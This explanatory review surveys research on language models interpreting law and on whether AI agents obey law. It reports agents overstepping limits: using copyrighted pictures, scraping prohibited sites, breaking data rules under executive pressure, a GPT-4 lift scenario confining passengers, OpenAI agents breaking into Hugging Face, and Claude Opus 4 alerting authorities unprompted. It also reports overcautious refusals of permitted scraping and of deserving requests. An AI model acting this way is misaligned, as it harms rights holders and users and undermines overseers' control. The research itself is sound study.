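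The wording of a question can also change the answer. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered installing a trampoline. Judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have also used chatbots to interpret law. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) showed that very subtle changes in how a judge words a question like Newsom's can produce opposite answers. They recommend that judges use chatbots to look for arguments they have overlooked, not as evidence of what a word means. Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five questions of legal interpretation and found that answers from a range of models depended considerably on the phrasing.

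A larger experiment, *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in 138 insurance disputes, wording the question in nine ways. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer every time. This makes the models look worse than they were. Most were small or had received little training beyond predicting text, and some of the wordings were confusing, such as asking whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Even so, a lawyer who tried several wordings could often have found one that produced the answer a client wanted.

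*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) similarly criticises scholars who favour using language models to interpret legal texts, calling their experimental results brittle and often arbitrary.

### Which findings hold for newer models?

Developers have since replaced nearly all the models that gave unstable answers in these experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The finding that models stick closely to the legal materials has held up better, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so even more than GPT-4o. When Posner and Saran reworded GPT-5's instructions to say that it was taking part in an experiment, it again followed the law in every run. This was only one change of wording in one dispute, but it suggests that recent models can reliably find the answer when the documents settle the question.

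There is less reason to think the problem has gone away for close cases. Users cannot turn down GPT-5's randomness. When Bhargava and colleagues had six recent models choose between equally qualified job candidates, all six favoured whichever candidate came first, so an irrelevant detail could still decide the result when nothing relevant did.

Different models may also agree when the law does not settle a question. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded 15 answers to essay questions from the Thai bar exam. All 29 agreed where the regulations prescribed how to grade. Where the regulations did not, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models gave grades that matched or came close to the reading most of the examiners preferred. Someone who consulted only the models could easily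 have concluded that there was only one reasonable view. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the same concern about Judge Newsom's questions, because asking a chatbot what a word means assumes that there is one correct answer.

Consistency alone would not make a model a good judge. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge who cannot be moved by argument denies the parties a fair hearing, and that one who always sides with the more skilful advocate is not really deciding the case. They use 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland to measure how far models' decisions depend on the quality of the advocate.

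### Is formalism good for the rule of law?

If a model does stick to the legal materials more strictly than judges do, the simplest argument in its favour is Fuller's requirement of congruence, that officials apply the rules as declared. A commander's later remorse has little to do with whether he aided war crimes, and a less likeable man who did the same things should get the same verdict. Posner and Saran also discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. A statistical model predicted this risk better than the judges did, partly because many judges also considered the seriousness of the crime and public safety. Using the model could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

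Posner and Saran are nevertheless sceptical of machine formalism. They argue that law is always incomplete, and that judges who bend it preserve public confidence by preventing absurd or unpopular results. They write that if the realists are right, a model's formalism "poses a danger to the rule of law". They add that GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal much as students did, and that nobody thinks students make better judges than professionals.

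The comparison with students is not convincing. Professional judges are surely better than students at many things, but the experiment doesn't show that favouring a likeable defendant is part of what makes them better. Adding up damages accurately would still be a merit in a machine even if students did it better than judges.

The damages cap is a better example for the realists, because the objection to it is a moral view about all injured people rather than a liking for one of them. Fourteen American state supreme courts have struck down such caps as unconstitutional, but they did so openly, in rulings that the losing side could read and criticise. None of the 17 judges who avoided the Kansas cap in the South Dakota version mentioned it in their reasons. If they decided as they did because of the cap, the defendant became liable for another $500,000 on a ground he had no chance to answer.

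So where the law settles the answer, a formalist model serves the rule of law well, while judges who secretly depart from the law do not. The realists have a stronger point where the law deliberately leaves a choice. South Dakota's standard lets a court weigh a case's connections to each state, and a model that always picks the parties' home state may not be weighing them at all. A model's developer also has some say in how literally it should read the law. Kolt and colleagues list formalism and purposivism, which means reading a rule in light of its purpose, among the options for designing a legally aligned system. If a developer chose one of them, that choice would apply in every court that used the model.

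Posner and Saran can imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes under rules it can apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. That arrangement would suit the Wyoming rule better than the South Dakota standard.

### Judges' official account of themselves

Posner and Saran suggest that a language model is less swayed by sympathy than human judges are because it learns from what judges and others write. It has absorbed, they suggest, the "official story" told in published opinions and textbooks, in which judges apply rules and ignore everything else. A predictor fitted to the votes of the 31 judges would have learned to favour the sympathetic defendant.

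The explanations people gave in the war crimes experiment fit this suggestion. None of the judges mentioned sympathy, although it appears to have affected their votes. GPT-4o's explanations were even more orthodox. It discussed precedent in 99% of them and policy in none, while the judges discussed precedent in 61% and policy in 16%.

Posner and Saran tried hard to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it that real judges often consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's good works but dismissed them. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it answered for every version of the case that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction, so it apparently had not learned that sympathy affects judges' votes.

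Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, an article by Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would uphold the commander's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But when they told it to adopt each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a "legal realist", it gave policy reasons for the result that the precedent already supported.

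Training after the first stage could also explain this behaviour. Posner and Saran mention that developers may have built in a guardrail that favours following the law. Shapira and colleagues found that further training moves models' predictions towards conduct that people endorse, which could have a similar effect. Running the appeal on both a base model and its further-trained version would help separate the two explanations.

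GPT-4o and both Llama 4 models sometimes avoided the damages cap, as the judges did. In a third of its wrong decisions, GPT-4o gave the absence of a cap in Nebraska as a reason for choosing that state's law. Courts have published their objections to damages caps, so a model could have learned them from legal texts. Most of the models showed no sign of having learned to let someone off because he seemed likeable, which is a reason judges do not give in writing.

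## Can language models apply the purpose of a rule and recognise when a rule does not bind?

The purpose of a rule may be a good reason to depart from its words, unlike liking a defendant. Suppose a council bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet and safe, and an ambulance drives in to collect an injured child. A textualist judge goes by the ordinary meaning the words had when the lawmaker enacted them, and will find that the ambulance broke the rule unless another law makes an exception. A purposivist judge reads the words in light of what the rule is for, and may find that the ambulance did not break it. In 1958, Fuller used a harder case against Hart, in which local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. He thought nobody could say whether the ban covers the truck without asking what the ban is for.

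### The letter and the purpose

Engel and McAdams's *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024) tested only the meaning of the word "vehicle". They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether objects such as a bus, a bicycle and a skateboard are vehicles, ran each prompt 100 times, and compared the answers with a survey of more than 2,800 English speakers. According to Posner and Saran, the model's answers matched the survey reasonably well. One objection, made in a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, is that the share of positive answers is only the probability that the model will answer yes, which need not reflect how people use the word. The survey partly meets this objection for "vehicle", but a judge is most likely to consult a model about words that nobody has surveyed.

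To test whether models also respond to a rule's purpose, researchers need cases where the purpose conflicts with the wording. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) wrote such cases for four rules in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. The rules banned vehicles from a park, dogs from a restaurant, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals. The restaurant banned dogs to stop pets from disturbing customers.

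| Who comes in | Breaks the words | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A man with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind man with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| A man with a badly behaved monkey | No | Yes |
| Colleagues meeting over dinner | No | No |

115 people and four language models rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that a person had broken a rule. Violating the rule's wording and defeating its purpose each raised the ratings, for people and for all four models. In cases from earlier published research, violating the wording raised the models' ratings by about 3.1 to 4.2 points, and defeating the purpose raised them by about 1.7 to 2.6.

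The models might have memorised those cases, so Nunes and colleagues also wrote matching ones that were not online when developers trained the models. The ratings followed the same pattern. Both people and every model gave the rule's words slightly less weight in the new cases. The researchers did not expect this difference, because they had designed the two sets to be equivalent, so the models can't have learned it from published results. This is good evidence that the models had learned something general about how people apply rules. Four newer and cheaper models also tracked people's average ratings closely, with a median correlation of about 0.91 across different instructions and a reversed scale.

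The models did less well at ignoring an irrelevant detail. People who must answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose than people who must wait fifteen. The researchers put these time limits into the models' prompts, but the limits were irrelevant because the models produced a single number either way and had no less time to do it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 were unaffected. Gemini Pro found a violation in 70% of the cases where only the wording of the rule was broken when prompted to reflect, but in 54% when prompted to hurry. All four newer models also reacted, in different directions. These effects were small and fragile compared with those of the rule's wording and purpose, but they are still failures to track legal reasons.

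A model's answers can also match the public's and still be wrong about the law. Whether the blind man broke the restaurant's rule is a different question from whether the restaurant can legally turn him away, which disability law may settle. The models' ratings also varied less than people's, so a judge who asked a model about the guide dog many times could learn what people think on average but would probably underestimate how much they disagree.

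Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that following either the letter or the spirit of the law is unsafe for an AI system that has to obey it. A system that follows only the letter may adopt the nearest strategy that technically satisfies the wording. Following the spirit requires moral or social judgement, which brings back the disagreements that the law was supposed to settle. The second point is too strong for simple rules, since people with very different moral views can agree on why a restaurant bans dogs. It is more convincing for a tax statute that several parties supported for different reasons.

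### Canons of interpretation for AI principles

AI developers face the same problem with their own rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises answers according to written principles. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and these judgements guide further training. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives a model the work of a judge without the precedents, legislative records and appeals that constrain judges. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. After learning of a lockdown due to a deadly virus, it locked two passengers in the lift to keep them safe.

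He and colleagues turned 56 of Anthropic's principles into rules and asked five open-weight models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. To measure disagreement, the researchers used entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of interpreters who give verdict y. If the verdict is yes or no, D is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one of twelve interpreters disagrees with the rest, D is about 0.41.

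One remedy is to leave the rule unchanged and instruct every model how to interpret it. The researchers wrote twelve such instructions. One asks for a narrow reading, like textualism, and another for a broad one, like purposivism. The other ten adapt canons of construction, the rules of thumb that courts use to interpret statutes. Under the omitted-case canon, for example, judges should not add anything that the text leaves out. On the five rules that divided the models most, disagreement was at or near its highest without any of these instructions. But the benefit varied by rule, and only a few of the instructions helped with one that required answers to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

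The other remedy rewrites the rule:

1. A model judges conversations under each of the twelve instructions in turn, so that it stands in for twelve interpreters.
2. The researchers pick out conversations on which these interpreters split almost evenly.
3. A smaller model receives three of these conversations and writes ten new versions of the rule.
4. A program keeps the version that produces the least disagreement on other disputed conversations. It repeats the process for up to ten rounds, and stops early if the improvement becomes negligible.

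He and his colleagues also trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement among the interpreters and for staying close to the original wording. They tested the rewritten rules on 5,000 new conversations. The table shows shortened versions of the rules and the average entropy for the best revisions.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
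| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

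For the rule about overall threats, this is like going from one dissenter in every conversation to one dissenter in every twelfth conversation.

Some of the improvement probably came from weakening the rules. If a user asks for a pancake recipe, a narrow reader would say the recipe breaks the original rule on torture because it does nothing to oppose torture, while a broad reader would ignore the rule as irrelevant. Both can agree that the recipe satisfies the revised rule, which only forbids condoning torture. But if a user praises torture and the model changes the subject, the response may satisfy the revised rule but not the original. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change of meaning in the ones that He and colleagues selected, but a duty to oppose something is clearly stronger than a duty not to condone it. He and colleagues accept that agreement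 among interpreters does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

### Overruled and repealed law

A system may interpret a rule correctly even if the rule is no longer law. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-5 was right to apply the Kansas damages cap because the documents presented it as valid, but applying a cap that a court had struck down would be a serious mistake in a real case.

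Lawyers call a decision "good law" if later cases have not destroyed its authority. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) describes how a later court can overrule a decision, criticise its reasoning or distinguish it from the new facts. Publishers employ legal editors to record when this happens. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions on appeal. The researchers left general case law out of the search tool they were building for defence lawyers, partly because the problem of automatically detecting overturned decisions is still unsolved.

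Models can miss an overruling even when they have the text that announces it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full opinions from 236 pairings of a US Supreme Court decision with the precedent or precedents it had expressly overruled. Asked which cases the court had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete and correct answer 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. GPT-5 was right about 82% of overrulings since 1954 but only 6 of the 17 before 1882.

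The researchers then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. GPT-5 wrongly said no in 55 of the 236 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" in 131. The researchers also reversed the question, asking whether the older case had overruled the newer one. Both models were right every time, but so would a model that always answered "false", because that was always the correct answer. A third model, Qwen3, scored 97% on the reversed question but only 1% on the original.

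When a statute is amended, a model's training data may contain many copies of the old version and none of the new one. For example, before January 2025, German tenants who objected to an eviction notice on grounds of hardship had to do so in a signed document, but now an email is enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests models on 312 questions built around such amendments. In some, the law had changed after the models were trained. In others, an older version applied because of when the events happened. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models reached the right legal result, excluding questions that needed several provisions.

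| Model | Governing law | Model alone | With web search | With statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Changed after training | 40 | 47 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Changed after training | 24 | 63 | 83–87 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version | 50 | 47 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35 | 64 | 79–81 |

The 40% for ChatGPT-5.1 overstates its ability, since many questions had a yes-or-no answer. It applied the right version of the law in only 14% of cases, and its reasoning was never fully correct. The test was harsh in one respect on models working alone, because the prompt told them to answer only from the legal texts provided, or else to reply that they had too little information, but it provided no texts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave that reply 22 times, which was arguably the right response. ChatGPT-5.1 never did, although "I don't know" would have been much more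 useful to a tenant than a confident statement of the old rule.

Web search was an unreliable remedy because it tends to find current law. On questions where an older version governed, models with web search did clearly worse when the events were further in the past. In the filtered system, a simple program takes the date from the question and removes every version of the statute that was not in force then, so the model doesn't have to check validity itself.

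The filter works if the date in the question is the one that matters, but working out which event matters can be difficult. The Chinese judgments that Huang and colleagues used often involve several events on either side of a change in the law. More reasoning seldom helped with these cases. When the older law governed, Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 3% at every reasoning setting. A reminder to consider retroactivity and the timing of events raised its score to only about 10%, but raised GPT-5.4's from 24% to 42% at its highest reasoning setting. The reminder gave no rule for choosing between the versions of the law.

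Even a system that always checks whether a rule is valid depends on the records it consults. The record used in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) is only a list of which document replaced which, and when. Such a list would have no entry for a statute that parliament repealed without replacing. The paper points to fuller models of legal change, which distinguish when a rule is in force, when it has effect and when it applies.

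### Unjust and unauthorised rules

A rule can be up to date and still be deeply unjust, or come from a body that had no power to make it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested how language models respond when people ask for help in getting around such rules. They had a model generate 1,290 requests involving 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and clubs. In the control cases, the rule was just and properly applied. In the others, there was a reason not to comply:

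- The authority had no right to make the rule.
- The rule itself was unjust, absurd or obsolete.
- The authority applied the rule unfairly, for instance retroactively or without any appeal.
- The rule was sound, but the person had a compelling reason to break it.

One request came from a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The researchers kept only cases in which a reasonable person would immediately see the problem. They then collected answers from 18 model configurations across seven model families.

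The models gave usable help in 24.6% of the cases with a defective rule or a good excuse, and in 4.2% of the control cases. They responded to the difference between the two groups, but still declined about three quarters of the requests that the researchers thought deserved help. More than half of the requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. That explains only part of the result, because the models also declined about 60% of the remaining requests.

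The models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of the cases where it did not, though human reviewers found that the automated grader credited them with this too often. Most refusals included such a discussion. As with repealed law, the models could often recognise the problem, but this did not change what they did.

The GPT-5.4 models helped with 8% to 11% of these requests. Grok-4 helped with 58%, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade good rules. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok-4 is more permissive without being more discriminating. This is slightly unfair, because the gap between its two rates is 24.5 percentage points, wider than the average of about 20 across all the models. But helping with a third of requests to evade good rules is hardly consistent with respecting the law.

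The 75% refusal rate is not an error rate, because Pattison and colleagues counted answers that only suggested a complaint or a lawyer as refusals. They deliberately excluded requests for help with either. If a housing association exceeds its powers in a country with working courts, advising the resident to go to court is a good answer, and probably the best one for the rule of law. The same advice is of little use to the journalist if the government controls the courts.

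### Should a system judge legitimacy for itself?

The main argument for deferring to law is that the public has some control over it. Kolt and colleagues argue that democratic law ideally comes from transparent and accountable processes that a political community recognises as legitimate, while private companies mostly decide how AI systems should behave. A model that set aside statutes it judged unjust would put its developer's choices above the legislature's. This is worse because models differ widely, so whether someone got help to break a law would depend on which chatbot they used.

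A chatbot also has only the user's side of the story. Pattison and colleagues included enough facts in each request to show what was wrong with the rule, but a real user can leave facts out or make them up. A model that uses its own judgement can also act against its users. As He and colleagues mention, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert the authorities to user conduct it considered "egregiously immoral", although the company had not explicitly programmed it to do so.

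O'Keefe and colleagues, whose proposal Hernandez Delgado examines, warn of "AI henchmen", systems that serve their principals whether or not the orders are legal. A system that obeyed the law would refuse illegal orders, but it could still enforce a cruel statute. Hernandez Delgado notes that laws can lag behind social change and embody the biases of dominant groups. Oppressive governments have needed thousands of officials to carry out their laws, and some refused, delayed or warned the victims. Replacing these officials with perfectly obedient software would remove that check on the government.

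Part of this conflict disappears if the system first checks whether an order is lawful. Robodebt's instruction to average people's incomes conflicted with the statute. A system that compared the two could have objected without judging whether welfare policy was just, and its objection would have upheld parliament's authority. Legal systems already rank their rules to settle such conflicts, as when US federal law overrides a conflicting state law. But the system would have to check validity without a reminder, which models still do badly. It should also not make the final decision, because declaring a statute unconstitutional and ignoring it would take over the work of a court. It could instead stop, explain the conflict and refer the matter to an official or a judge.

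This leaves statutes that are valid, public and gravely unjust. Raz and Bingham would disagree about whether enforcing them serves the rule of law, and an experiment can't settle that disagreement. How a system refuses also matters. If it openly declines to take part, the government can still look for someone else to carry out the law, and citizens can see that the government had to do so. If it secretly sabotages the law, it takes the decision away from everyone else, and nobody can challenge its reasons.

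## Do AI agents obey the law when they carry out tasks?

In most experiments so far, a language model judged someone else's conduct or answered a question about the law. An AI agent, usually a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, can also carry out tasks. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a company founder who has one agent collect market data from websites, another search patents for product ideas and a third write forecasts for investors. The agents could breach a website's terms, infringe a patent and mislead the investors without anyone telling them to. Kolt calls agents subjects of law in a practical sense because their conduct either complies with the law or breaks it, although they currently have no legal duties of their own.

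An AI agent can know the law and still break it. Kolt and colleagues point out that most legal tests of AI measure capability, such as whether a model can interpret a contract, rather than whether an agent obeys the law while doing some other job. To test obedience, researchers have to give the agent an ordinary task and record what it does.

### Legal alignment and law-following AI

Kolt and colleagues divide legal alignment into three pathways, which use the content of law, its methods and its institutions. In the first, developers design an agent to follow the rules that would bind a human doing the same job. For example, a coding agent building a website would check a picture's licence before copying it.

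Legal method helps when instructions are vague. Suppose a user asks a system to find out who runs an anonymous social media account, and the developer has told the system only to "respect privacy". The system could interpret that instruction as a court would interpret a statute, by looking at how similar cases were decided and what the instruction is meant to achieve.

Designers of AI agents can use legal institutions as a model. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, limits an employee's authority and sometimes requires the employee to ask the employer what an instruction means. An AI assistant with access to a bank account could work under the same rules.

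Only the use of the law's content directly requires an agent to obey the law. A system could interpret its developer's rules as carefully as a judge interprets statutes and still break the law if those rules allowed it.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes obedience to the law the central requirement for AI agents. It expects that agents able to do computer work as well as human experts will also be able to commit crimes and other legal wrongs by computer. Hernandez Delgado summarises the proposal as saying that developers should build agents that refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people the agents work for. Human agents already have this duty. An employee who breaks the law on an employer's instructions is still responsible, which stops employers from profiting by having someone else do the harm.

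The proposal would also let the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado thinks this is the most feasible part of the proposal, because Spain and the United Kingdom already treat some investment funds similarly. A regulator can sanction such a fund even though it is not a legal person.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes its strictest requirement for government. It argues that before officials give agents government power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

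### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec requires its models to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's original constitution for Claude included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version no longer includes those texts, but Kolt and colleagues still count it among the documents that incorporate legal principles. Kolt notes that compliance with the law is not among the constitution's "hard constraints", the limits Claude must never cross, and suggests that developers could give law its own section, which would take precedence over the rest.

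A written requirement does not show that a model meets it. Models from both companies have done poorly on simple tests of obedience.

### Choosing a picture

Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), in *Copyright-Bench*, gave 11 models three commercial jobs: choosing a picture for a website, for a T-shirt or cap, and for a presentation to investors. The agents chose from 200 photographs, half of them public-domain images from the US National Park Service and half copyrighted images from a commercial library. The researchers paired each public-domain photograph with a copyrighted one of similar subject and quality, and a suitable lawful picture was always available. They also checked that no watermark showed which photographs were copyrighted. An agent had to open the information stored with the file to find out whether a picture was free to use.

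The neutral prompt did not mention copyright. In the others, the researchers told the agent to respect intellectual property, to hurry, or to hurry and not worry about licences. They ran each combination of job and prompt 240 times per model, and 176 people did equivalent tasks. The table shows the percentage of times that some of the models, and the people, chose a copyrighted picture, averaged over the three jobs.

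| | Neutral | Respect copyright | Hurry | Hurry, ignore licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36 | 2 | 36 | 48 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38 | 11 | 40 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 10 | 42 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 13 | 43 | 26 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 45 | 19 | 48 | 52 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50 | 25 | 54 | 66 |

Half of the pictures were under copyright, so anyone who ignored the licences would pick a copyrighted one about half the time. Llama-4-Scout picked them at about that rate under the neutral prompt, and the people and the best agents picked them only somewhat less often. Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations by three of the models and found that in about 45 the agent had never opened the licence information. Agents and people therefore got similar results largely because both often chose a picture without checking its licence.

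When told in the prompt to respect copyright, nearly all the people chose lawfully. The agents improved a lot but still failed in 10% to 25% of runs. The improvement shows that the agents could tell restricted pictures from the others, and that by default they often did not try. The remaining failures suggest that checking was not enough. In about a quarter of the 100 violations, the agent read the copyright notice and used the picture anyway. Some agents assumed that the user had already bought the rights to everything in the project folder. Others looked at so many pictures that they lost track of which ones were restricted.

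The comparison with people is imprecise. The study had only about 15 people for each of its 12 combinations of job and prompt, and the 2% represents a single person. The difference between people and the best agents could be due to chance, but the difference between people and Llama-4-Scout is too large for that.

The assumption about the project folder is also plausible, because companies do buy licences from picture libraries, and a copyright notice does not show that this company lacked one. But a careful employee would have asked, or used the equally good picture that needed no licence. Agents completed more than 98% of the tasks, so their users would have lost nothing if the agents had obeyed the law.

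A user's indifference to licences does not change copyright law, so a system that tracked legal reasons would choose the same way whatever the user's attitude. Yet when told to ignore licences, the open-weight models and the people broke the rules more often than under the neutral prompt, while all seven proprietary models broke them less often. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright may have made the proprietary models more careful. An agent that needs such a reminder will often break the law for ordinary users, who seldom give one.

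### Copying websites

Many websites forbid scraping, the automated copying of their content. In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six agents to scrape the front pages of 1,895 popular sites. Of these, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated visitors should not access. The researchers used the other 269 to measure how often agents refused permitted requests. The table shows the percentage of sites prohibiting scraping that each agent did not scrape under four of the eight prompts.

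| | Neutral | Links to the rules | Text of the rules and a legal warning | "Ignore" the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0 | 42 | 86 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0 | 17 | 86 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0 | 14 | 61 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0 | 5 | 63 | 10 |
| Grok 4.2 | 11 | 8 | 60 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| People | 49 | 57 | 65 | Not tested |

The paper's abstract describes people's compliance as comparable to the agents', but under the neutral prompt people complied far more often. This gap is weak evidence that people were much better at following the rules, because they also refused to scrape 39% of the sites that allowed it. Permission changed their refusal rate by only 10 percentage points, or 19 with the legal warning. Their screen also had a "Do not scrape" button, which presented refusal as a normal choice, while the agents simply received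 an order.

By the same measure, the best agents did far better than people when the prompt included the text of the rules. Without any warning, Claude left alone 84% of the prohibited sites and refused only 8% of the permitted ones, a difference of 75 points before rounding. Its 99.7% in the last column is much less impressive because it also refused 98.5% of the permitted sites. The word "ignore" seems to have made it refuse almost every site, whatever the rules.

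Agents often opened the rules and then broke them. When given links, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, but it left only 14% of prohibited sites alone. Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 violations by the six agents. The agent had given a reason in 535 of them, and in about 70% of those it relied on a permissive robots.txt and disregarded the terms. This mistake was serious in this test because 1,024 of the prohibited sites banned scraping only in their terms. In another 18.5%, the agent misread the terms as allowing scraping. The researchers conclude that agents' failures come more from poor legal interpretation than from rejecting the rules outright.

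Part of this may have a simpler explanation. The agents' browsing tool returned only the first 8,000 characters of a page, so an agent could open the terms without seeing a ban further down. When the researchers pasted the terms into the prompt, they included up to 100,000 characters. Some links were also wrong. The link to Microsoft's terms led to a page about recycling, but Claude scraped the site anyway and mentioned only afterwards that it could not check the real terms. Claude also could not read the terms of Budget, a car rental company, but in that case it refused, so it had no reliable policy for what to do when it didn't know the law.

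Breaking a website's rules is not always illegal. Courts differ on when a website's terms are enforceable, and the researchers do not claim that every violation in their test broke the law. They also counted a site as prohibiting scraping if its terms banned copying in general. The percentages are therefore best read as measuring how well the agents followed website owners' published rules.

### Orders from the boss

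Agents in companies will sometimes get instructions that conflict with the law. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAC-Bench, a test of how agents handle these conflicts. The researchers generated 4,128 scenarios from 847 rules, which they extracted from sources such as European and Chinese data protection law and computer security standards. The agents worked in simulated offices with databases and files, where the researchers could inspect every action as well as the final result. An agent might, for instance, produce a perfect salary report after taking far more personal data than it needed.

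For each task, the researchers scored violations as

violation = Σ wᵣvᵣ / Σ wᵣ

where vᵣ is 1 if the agent broke rule r and 0 if it did not, and wᵣ is the seriousness of the rule. Compliance is 1 minus the average violation. If an agent encrypts a file as required (weight 3) but fails to log its access (weight 1), its compliance for that task is 75%. A compliance rate of 75% could therefore mean that an agent broke a rule in every task.

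The table gives some results as percentages. Under authority pressure, the request appeared to come from a senior executive. Combined pressure added an urgent deadline. The figures come from two experiments, so small differences between the pressure columns mean little.

| Model | Compliance, no pressure | Compliance, authority | Compliance, combined | Tasks completed, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
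| Claude-3.5 | 99 | 79 | 46 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 62 | 39 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 40 | 35 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94 | 36 | 22 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 30 | 20 | 94 |

Without pressure the models followed nearly all the rules, so ignorance of the rules cannot explain why they followed fewer under pressure. The results don't support Zhao and colleagues' description of the pattern as "Machiavellian" and of some models as cunning. An agent that skips a security check because a chief executive seems to have approved it may just be too obedient. Some of the rules came from standards or company policies, which an executive may have the power to waive. An agent that respected the law would have to distinguish these from data protection law, which no executive can waive.

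Compliance also depended on how the agents were organised. Under combined pressure, GPT-4o followed 72% of the weighted rules when it worked alone and explained each step, but 39% when it worked in a hierarchy of agents. The researchers think responsibility got lost between agents that each handled part of a task. MAC-Bench had no human comparison, so it can't show whether employees would have resisted the same orders better.

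Agents have also crossed such lines outside simulated offices. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Which law, and whose intent?

Better training might fix many of these failures, but first someone has to decide which laws the agent should obey. Suppose a user in Madrid asks a Californian company's agent, running on servers in Ireland, to copy an article from a Japanese newspaper. The laws of all four places might apply. Kolt and colleagues suggest that agents could use location data and up-to-date databases of local law, but they leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law applies.

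GPT-5 chose the right state's law in every run of Posner and Saran's car accident case, where the parties' briefs set out the issue. Models did much worse in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where they had to notice that an older version of the law governed. An agent carrying out a task is usually in that harder position, because nobody tells it that it has to choose which law applies.

Many crimes also require a guilty mind, and negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done. Kolt describes two ways to apply such rules to agents. Lawmakers could adapt the concepts, for example by defining intent for algorithms or setting a "reasonable robot" standard. Alternatively, developers could design agents to avoid anything that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. Laws on advanced AI in California and New York already use similar wording. They refer to conduct by a model that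 would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

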